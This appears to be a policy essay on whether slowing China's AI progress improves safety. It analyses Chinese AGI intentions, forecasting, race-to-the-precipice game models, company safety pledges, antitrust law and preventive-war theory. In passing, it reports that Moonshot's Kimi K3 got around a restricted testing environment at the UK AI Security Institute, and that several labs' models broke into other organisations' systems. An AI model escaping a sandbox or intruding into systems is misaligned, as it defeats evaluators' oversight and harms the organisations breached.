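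Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool computing power across public and private data centres, but linking scattered data centres falls far short of building one enormous training cluster. RAND also finds that the state has allocated AI chips inefficiently.

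The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, thinks people who look for a Chinese Manhattan Project misunderstand how China works. Under what Beijing calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. If so, Beijing could pursue AGI seriously without any single project that outsiders would recognise.

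Official language is the evidence that has changed most since 2025. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI across its economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does, in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious and uncommitted, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that this reading was safe in 2017 but isn't now, because the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. ChinaTalk seems right about the wording. But while one line in a long plan shows that Beijing is interested in AGI, it is weak evidence of how much Beijing will spend to get there.

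The companies are more openly ambitious. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, and that Zhipu will spend money from its domestic listing on the same goal. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

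*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that leading state-funded institutes are exploring approaches to AGI that don't rely only on large models, including "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the world. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian asks what people mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". Her example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as making decisions about AI mainly with the goal of reaching AGI before others. By that definition, there is little sign that the Chinese government is racing, but some Chinese companies may be, and the case that nobody in China is racing has weakened since 2025.

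A rival can be worth delaying even if it isn't racing. Beijing's attitude therefore matters mainly because only the state could pool China's chips or take over a project that was close to succeeding.

### What Beijing says

China's published targets for 2030 are to lead the world in AI, have a $100 billion AI industry and create more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. They include no date for AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

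Beijing also says AI could escape human control. According to NDTV's *Explained*, a safety framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator in 2024 said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, described this as the strongest such language in an outlet that authoritative, although the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down.

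Fear of AI hasn't made Beijing less competitive. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a senior official in September called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. In July Xi said AI must always be under human control, then criticised countries for stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a reference to the chip controls. China's official position is that AI is dangerous and that China must catch up, so American officials can use it to support either policy.

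### When AGI itself might arrive

Even a perfect reading of China's intentions wouldn't give a date, because forecasters disagree about when anyone will reach AGI.

| Who, in 2026 | What they are forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder (May) | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | about 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI (September) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
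| Metaculus, a forecasting site (July) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July) | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (June) | AGI | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (June) | AGI | 2050 (median) |

The Clark figure comes from The Decoder, and OpenAI's comes from its post *Research acceleration*. The institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

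The dates for the two Metaculus questions are about four years apart, which shows how much the definition matters. The earliest dates come from companies that sell AI, but the later ones aren't necessarily more reliable. The institute itself says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

China's date inherits all this uncertainty and adds some of its own. Suppose an analyst's guess about the American date has a standard deviation of five years, and the guess about how far China will trail has one of six months. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the Chinese date is

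√(5² + 0.5²) ≈ 5.02 years.

Nearly all the uncertainty about when China will reach AGI comes from uncertainty about when AGI will arrive at all. Not knowing the size of the American lead adds only about nine days. The lead is much easier to estimate than the date, because whatever makes AGI come later than expected delays both countries and cancels out. That helps Washington, because the lead usually mattered more than the date in the earlier break-even test.

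Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive cancels out of the estimated lead only if both countries take much the same route. If China reached AGI through embodied AI and American companies through language models, the two dates could vary independently. With a standard deviation of five years for each date, the standard deviation of the lead would then be about seven years instead of six months. Most leading Chinese laboratories build large models and learn from American ones, so six months is probably closer. But CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* warns that advances may take forms that outsiders fail to recognise as intelligence.

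### What outsiders can see

| Sign | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Roughly how much computing power a country has | What the computers are doing |
| Chip imports | Declared purchases | Smuggled chips and those rented abroad |
| Released models | What a laboratory could do at release | Stronger models it keeps private |
| Official documents | What Beijing tells its officials to do | Secret plans, and what officials actually do |

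*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress. It recommends that an American government project spend heavily on assessing that progress accurately, for example by estimating data centres' energy use from electricity grid data, tracking chip smuggling, and keeping lists of the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Tracking researchers' movements may be especially useful, because a sudden gathering of the best ones in one place would be hard to explain as ordinary business. Similarly, during the Second World War, Soviet physicists noticed that their American colleagues had stopped publishing on fission.

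Import figures alone are a poor guide to Chinese companies' computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba get much of theirs from Nvidia chips outside China, according to the introduction to a guest column by Afra in ChinaTalk. Licences have been required for rented chips since November, and they could give Washington a record of some of this use. If the rule drives Chinese companies to Huawei's chips at home, Washington will see less.

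Released models are the best available evidence of a rival's progress, because outsiders can test them directly. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around a restricted testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and foreign governments learned something about its abilities that they could not have learned by counting chips. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such limits might be a sensible precaution, like Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but they would look like concealment to Washington.

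Outsiders mostly can't see a laboratory's unreleased models, its new algorithms, or how much of its research is already done by AI. These are the most important things to know shortly before AGI, when a threat of sabotage would also depend on them. Outsiders also can't see what Xi privately believes about AGI. Washington can count chips to learn what China could do, but not what it will do. American analysts went wrong in 1960 by treating Soviet capacity as a forecast.

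### The cost of being wrong

If Washington assumes China is racing when it isn't, it takes on the burden of controls that gain little, and it may start the race it fears. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine Beijing Review, argues that talk of a race can push both sides to speed up. The magazine has an obvious interest in making that argument, but there is some evidence for it. Last year's American AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

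Beijing can make the same mistake about Washington. In The Cairo Review, Triolo worries that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. The secrecy of American laboratories makes that belief hard to correct.

If China is racing and Washington treats it as harmless, Washington loses the time in which controls would have worked. The West went about 15 years without understanding the Soviet biological programme, and was lucky that nobody used the programme's weapons in a war. A government that missed a Chinese breakthrough in self-improving AI might have only months to respond, too little time for slower controls to work.

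These costs give a rough rule for acting on a suspicion. Let *r* be the chance that China is racing, *X* the cost of a false alarm and *Y* the cost of missing a real race. Treating China as a racer is the better choice when

*r* > *X* / (*X* + *Y*).

If missing a race does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, a 10% chance that China is racing is enough to justify controls. People who find the evidence of a Chinese race thin can therefore still support them. The threshold is higher if a false alarm can start a race. Let the harm from a false alarm, *X*, be 10 and the harm from missing a race, *Y*, be 90, and suppose that treating a non-racing China as a racer has a 50% chance of provoking a race that does 50 units of harm. The expected harm from a false alarm is then 35, and the threshold rises to 28%.

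The evidence needed also depends on the measure. Better protection of model weights is unlikely to provoke anyone and does little harm if China is not racing, so a small suspicion justifies it. Sabotage would do great harm if the suspicion were wrong, so it would need far stronger evidence than Washington has. Chip controls fall in between, and the harm from a mistaken suspicion grows the longer they last. A government that adopts them on a suspicion should decide at the start what evidence would lead it to relax them. By the time the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, the American bomb project had too much momentum for the news about Germany to stop it.

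## What competition does to safety

Amodei's safety case for slowing China assumes that a developer with a longer lead will take more care. Since 2013 researchers have examined that assumption with formal models in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed. In the simplest model, a longer lead makes the leader safer, but a rival that is more afraid of losing makes the leader less safe. Slowing the rival can both lengthen the lead and make the rival more afraid of losing. AI companies already race each other, so their conduct is a partial test of the models.

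### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

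A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how bad a rival's win is for a team. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader has chosen some safety level *s*. To overtake it, the follower must set its own safety below *s* by more than the lead, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − lead. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The follower stays behind if

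*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, lead/*e*).

This is also the paper's result when all capabilities are public.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But if a slowing measure widens the lead only to 0.3 and also convinces the rival that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises from 0.5 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Slowing a rival helps only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity does. Here the lead grew by half, so the measure would have helped only if enmity had stayed below 0.75.

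The enmity in the formula is the follower's, because the derivation depends only on what would tempt the follower to overtake. In the case of the United States and China, Beijing's opinion of an American victory limits how careful American laboratories can be. Chip controls could worsen that opinion. Someone who thinks Beijing already regards American superintelligence as the worst possible outcome has less reason to worry about this, because enmity would already be at 1, the model's maximum.

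The model measures safety and capability on one scale, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of the capability a team gives up to be completely safe. The number of months the leader can spend on safety is its lead in months divided by *e*, up to the point where it is completely safe. When *e* is 1, the model's worst case, that equals the lead, which is Amodei's limit on pacing. When *e* is 0.5, a leader that is six and a half months ahead could spend 13 months on safety, because the follower would also rather keep some precautions than risk everything to win.

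### Which rival sets the limit

With more than two teams, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team. Adding teams shrinks that lead on average. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

The team in second place is probably American, which weakens the case for slowing China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If all rivals were equally hostile, slowing China would do nothing for the leader's safety.

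The leader's rivals are probably not equally hostile. Armstrong and colleagues mention different enmities as a possible refinement but don't work it out. One can still apply the two-team rule to each rival in turn and take the lower limit. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of another American company whose enmity is 0.2, and seven months ahead of a Chinese company whose enmity is 0.8. The leader could spend up to ten months on safety work if it faced only the American rival, and nearly nine if it faced only the Chinese one. Delaying China by six months raises the limit only to ten, because the American rival then sets it. If the American rival's enmity were 0.5, the limit would be four months no matter how slow China was.

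These numbers are invented, but they show that a longer lead over China may add little safety if American companies compete hard enough with each other.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared three cases, and their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| What teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 | Capabilities from 0 to 1.5, enmity 1 |
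|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 25% |
| Only their own | 78% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 52% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, takes the most care because it can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Better intelligence about China's capabilities could therefore make American laboratories less careful if it showed that the race was close.

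Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. In Armstrong's version the highest score always wins. In theirs, the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in score and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)).

With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, lead/*e*), so the earlier formula is a special case.

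More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners more reliably brings victory. When a race is not very decisive, public capabilities are safer than private ones, since a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble, but in a highly decisive race private capabilities are safer. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, private capabilities become the safer option when decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6.

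Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their fission results. By 1942 the Americans and British were far more certain that a bomb would work. They raced to build it and went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere.

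The paper suggests that states that expect rapid progress probably also think the race is decisive, and it warns that unfounded hype can raise the risk. It attributes enmity to hostility between the states and the size of the prize. Telling governments that AGI is near and that its owner will dominate the world therefore gives them two reasons to cut corners on safety, even if the claim is true.

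The paper also considers races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own care, so both take less care. Slowing China would leave this danger in place if a Chinese laboratory that came second could still lose control of its AI.

The model assumes that each state's capability is fixed at the start, that both states know how decisive the race is, and that neither can spy, share information or make an agreement. The historical cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since decisiveness is hard to measure and the paper infers it from what people said at the time.

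### A laggard with nothing to lose

In both models so far, a longer lead makes the leader safer if nothing else changes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022, *Safety Not Guaranteed*) found an exception by modeling a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each round, a state can wait or deploy the technology, and a state that knows more can choose a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that both states would suffer. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it without risk, unless the other state ends the race first.

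A laggard usually waits if it doesn't much mind losing, or if its cruder technology has little chance of working. Danger then increases if it catches up, because both states start deploying. But a laggard that hates losing and has a reasonable chance of success with its current technology will take the risk of deploying immediately. In one of the paper's examples, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries an 11% chance of disaster, while a state with more knowledge could deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance. Catching up would make such a laggard more careful.

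This weakens the case for pushing China back by a modest amount. A China six to nine months behind seems closer to the capable laggard than to the hopeless one. A measure that leaves it a year behind might make it reckless, while one that leaves it ten years behind might make it give up. The model doesn't show how far behind China would have to be to switch from recklessness to giving up, because it has only three levels of knowledge and doesn't measure gaps in time.

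Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In an example with enmity at 0.3, states avoid the most powerful version they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, they deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further research then brings the overall risk back down. When enmity is higher, safety research is more likely to help, because states are already willing to deploy dangerous versions. The time Amodei wants for alignment work could therefore raise the risk if it made AI only just safe enough for states to deploy.

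The model assumes both states learn at the same average rate, so it doesn't include a measure that slows one of them down. Its result is the least dangerous outcome consistent with both states acting in their own interest, and real governments may do worse. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. They think reducing enmity may work better.

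### Can rivals hold back without a government?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from Amodei's call for pacing and ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Each can see what the other is doing and respond.

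Both companies race if the risk of disaster is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each expects of the other. As a simple case, suppose the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, the two companies are level, and their profits would grow 10% a year at full speed. If safety research moves at 60% of full speed, keeping pace with it cuts their profit growth to 6%. Both do better by keeping pace if racing carries more than about a 4% chance of disaster a year. Even then, each might be tempted to pull ahead alone.

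The companies in this model care only about their own profits. A 3% annual chance of a catastrophe that killed millions of people would not slow them down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a competitor waits or deploys, because it enters everyone's payoff in the same way and cancels out. A leader that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model reduces the danger for both companies, but in this one, if a rival will deploy regardless, a company that waits faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize.

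Some evidence of how people behave in such races comes from a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched 338 people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised their risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

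The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last choice, with players more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was weaker and depended on how the data were analysed. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned, and the players risked only their own winnings.

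### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety promises depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2018 charter made the most cooperative promise, saying that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the charter also expressed concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, was more defensive. It said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

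Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is very close to *s* = min(1, lead/*e*), in which a company with no lead takes no precautions that would slow it down. The policy also resembles the behaviour of the players who became less careful when their opponents did.

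The defense of these clauses is that a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may only hand them the lead, an argument Amodei makes about China. But if every company reserves the right to relax when others do, one company's lapse can give all the others an excuse to do the same. The companies also judge for themselves whether they have a significant lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

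### A six-week delay

Nine months after Anthropic weakened its pledge, it slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei said that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

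The models predict some restraint from any company with a lead. Even if its rivals' enmity were at the maximum of 1, a company two months ahead could spend two months on safety work without falling behind. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore fits the models if Anthropic is in front. Otherwise, the delay is harder to explain as a response to competition alone, since Amodei himself called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

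Rivals had also slowed down, so the delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was responding to trouble it had already found, which takes less restraint than delaying a model in advance.

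Amodei explains the benefit of caution with what he calls the Race to the Top. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

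One can add this effect to the 2013 model. Suppose recruits and customers attracted by a company's caution win back a share *b* of the speed it loses. The leader's safety level becomes

*s* = min(1, lead / (*e* × (1 − *b*))).

If teams regain half the progress they lose by being cautious, the effect is the same as doubling the leader's lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20% without anyone having to slow a rival.

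Nobody has measured *b*, and Amodei has an interest in believing that it is large. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers partial support from economic theory. Firms that build products on an AI model invest more in safety when they compete over it. But stronger competition cuts their profits, which can reduce the total they invest. Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. It had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise may have had other causes.

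### Letting outsiders look

Other companies have been more willing to copy Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which it made on its own in September and had begun carrying out by November. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, recommends similar steps.

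The promise was probably easy to match because evaluators barely slow a company down. In the models, precautions matter because they reduce a company's speed, so a promise that doesn't slow anyone is a weak test of restraint. It may be useful mainly because it makes later restraint possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. American laboratories do keep strong AI models private for months, and evaluators could reveal a secret sprint sooner.

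This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information could raise the risk. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so a team can learn that the race is close, but no one can use the information to catch a cheat and respond. Evaluators might avoid much of the danger by confirming that a company was keeping to an agreed limit without publishing how capable its models were.

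### Shutting rivals out

Companies also try to slow each other. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, complaining that OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A year later, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of coding software, OpenAI said it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models and proposed 12 November 2026 as the cut-off date.

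These small measures to slow rivals suggest that enmity between American companies is well above zero. They probably have little effect on the lead, since a large laboratory can use its own models instead. They could still make later cooperation harder, although Anthropic's exception for safety tests shows that a company can restrict a rival's business use without cutting off information about risks.

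### Agreeing to slow down

The leading companies could try to end such a race by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. A promise by several companies to delay their next models could look much like an agreement to limit output.

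Antitrust law may not allow AI companies to slow down together, even for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said such arguments belonged in Congress. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

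Companies have other legal options. A company can slow down by itself and hope that others follow, as Anthropic has done. Companies can usually do joint safety research, which Congress has treated more leniently since 1984, and they can lobby together for a law that would slow them all. This may be one reason so much of their support for pacing has taken the form of essays and calls for legislation. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, voiced support for pacing after Amodei's September essay.

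A slowdown that applied to everyone would also warrant legal suspicion, because it would suit the companies already in front, whatever their motives. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting only the largest training runs, so that smaller competitors could catch up.

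A law that held the American companies to a common pace would also change what slowing China achieves. In the earlier example, the leading American company could spend nearly nine months on safety before a Chinese rival was tempted to overtake it. Delaying China by six months raised that limit only to ten months, because another American company was close behind. Under the law, that second company would no longer set the limit, and the same delay would raise it to about 16 months, provided that Beijing did not become more afraid of losing.

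## Whether slowing a rival makes war more likely

A rival that is more afraid of losing may take more risks with safety, as the race models predict. It may also attack. Political scientists have studied for decades when states attack, and their work suggests two ways that slowing a rival could lead to war. The rival could mistake a precaution for a threat, or it could correctly judge that it is losing ground and decide to fight before it gets weaker.

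### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening each other. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in response, and both become poorer and no safer. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Building a fortress is less threatening than raising a tank division, for example, because the tanks could also be used to invade.

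| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell defence from offence | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have reason to strike first | States alarm each other, but both can be safe at once |
| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may pay | Safest |

AI seems to belong in the top row. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that the algorithms that run a supply chain can also coordinate a drone swarm.

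Analysts disagree about whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that it could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines. James Fearon, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AI would favour the defender on land, because an attacker has to cross open ground under fire that AI has made more accurate. He adds that commanders who suspect hackers have got into their systems may hesitate to start any complicated operation.

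Export controls, like tanks, can be used for defence or attack. A ban that gives American laboratories an extra year for safety work looks the same to Beijing as one that gives them a year's head start on dominating China. Amodei defends the controls as a way to gain time for safety work, while the American AI Action Plan refers to global dominance.

Protecting one's own AI is less alarming. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, points out that most protective measures add little offensive military power. Guarding model weights also adds little.

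Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI easier to recognise. It would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from rich markets. The cartel might calm fears about drones and targeting software, but it would do much less to calm fears about a civilian laboratory close to AGI, because rivals fear what its general-purpose model could be used for next.

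### Why a weakening state may fight now

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that because war is destructive, there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why they may fail to reach it. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. A state may also be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a deal once it becomes stronger. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war for the second reason alone.

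Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. One state has an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance later.

If the weakening state fights now, it can expect

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

If the weakening state keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rival could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it will leave the weakening state at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the weakening state, less than it expects from war, so it fights.

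Both sides would have done better with a deal, and neither has misunderstood anything. The rival expects only 0.3 from a war now, so it would accept a split that gave it 0.4 and the weakening state 1.6. But the rival would then have to hand over 0.6 in the second period, when it could get much more by fighting, and nobody could make it keep that promise.

A smaller decline doesn't cause a war. If the weakening state would still have a 60% chance of winning later, the rival would leave it up to 0.7 in the second period, and peace would be worth up to 1.7. War and peace are equally good for the weakening state when its later chance is 40%. A more destructive war also favours peace. If the later chance stays at 10% but war does more than 0.25 of damage to each side, the weakening state does better to wait.

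Peace is worth as much as 1.7 to the weakening state only if the rival hands over the whole prize in the first period. If the rival hands over only half, peace is worth at most 1.2 and the weakening state fights. So a rising state that wants peace should make large concessions early.

### Who is weakening

A slowing measure is meant to weaken its target relative to its rival. The approach of AGI also weakens every country that expects not to have it. Chinese leaders who thought AGI was close could therefore see their country as weakening for both reasons.

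The controls so far have probably set China back by only two to six months, and that delay is hard to compare with the fall from 80% to 10% in the example. But a measure that came closer to giving America the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would also bring China closer to the dangerous case.

Whether China would gain from fighting also depends on its present strength. A state with an even chance of winning today expects 0.9 from fighting, less than the 1 it would get immediately from a generous offer. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and trails it in AI, so a general war would be a poor bet. Its chances are better in a fight near its own coast, or in covert sabotage that the United States might never trace.

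The example also shows a difficulty with negotiating from strength. Anthropic expects talks with Beijing to go better once the American lead is large. If Beijing waits until then, it will be weaker and Washington will have less reason to be generous. Washington could offer concessions early instead, but the one Beijing most obviously wants is an end to the controls.

The United States could also become the weakening state. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state might go to war to secure AGI for itself or deny it to a rival. In the abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge war unlikely overall, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

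The example suggests why. A state that already has AGI is strong today and will weaken as others catch up. Slowing a rival could then make war less likely, because a government that trusts its export controls to keep China behind has less reason to bomb Chinese data centres. It would have reason to attack only if it feared being overtaken, because peace would be worth up to 1.6 to a state that expected to fall back only to an even chance.

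All this depends on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarizes the RAND paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". If China's leaders think AGI is far off, they won't yet see their country as the weakening state.

### An embargo, a decision not to strike and a strike

The oil embargo on Japan is the most troubling precedent. In July 1941 Japan, which had been fighting in China for four years, moved troops into southern Indochina. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and his officials turned the freeze into an almost complete oil embargo, possibly harsher than he intended. Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its navy had enough for perhaps two years, or less if it fought. Meanwhile, American shipyards were building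 a fleet that would be far larger than Japan's by 1944.

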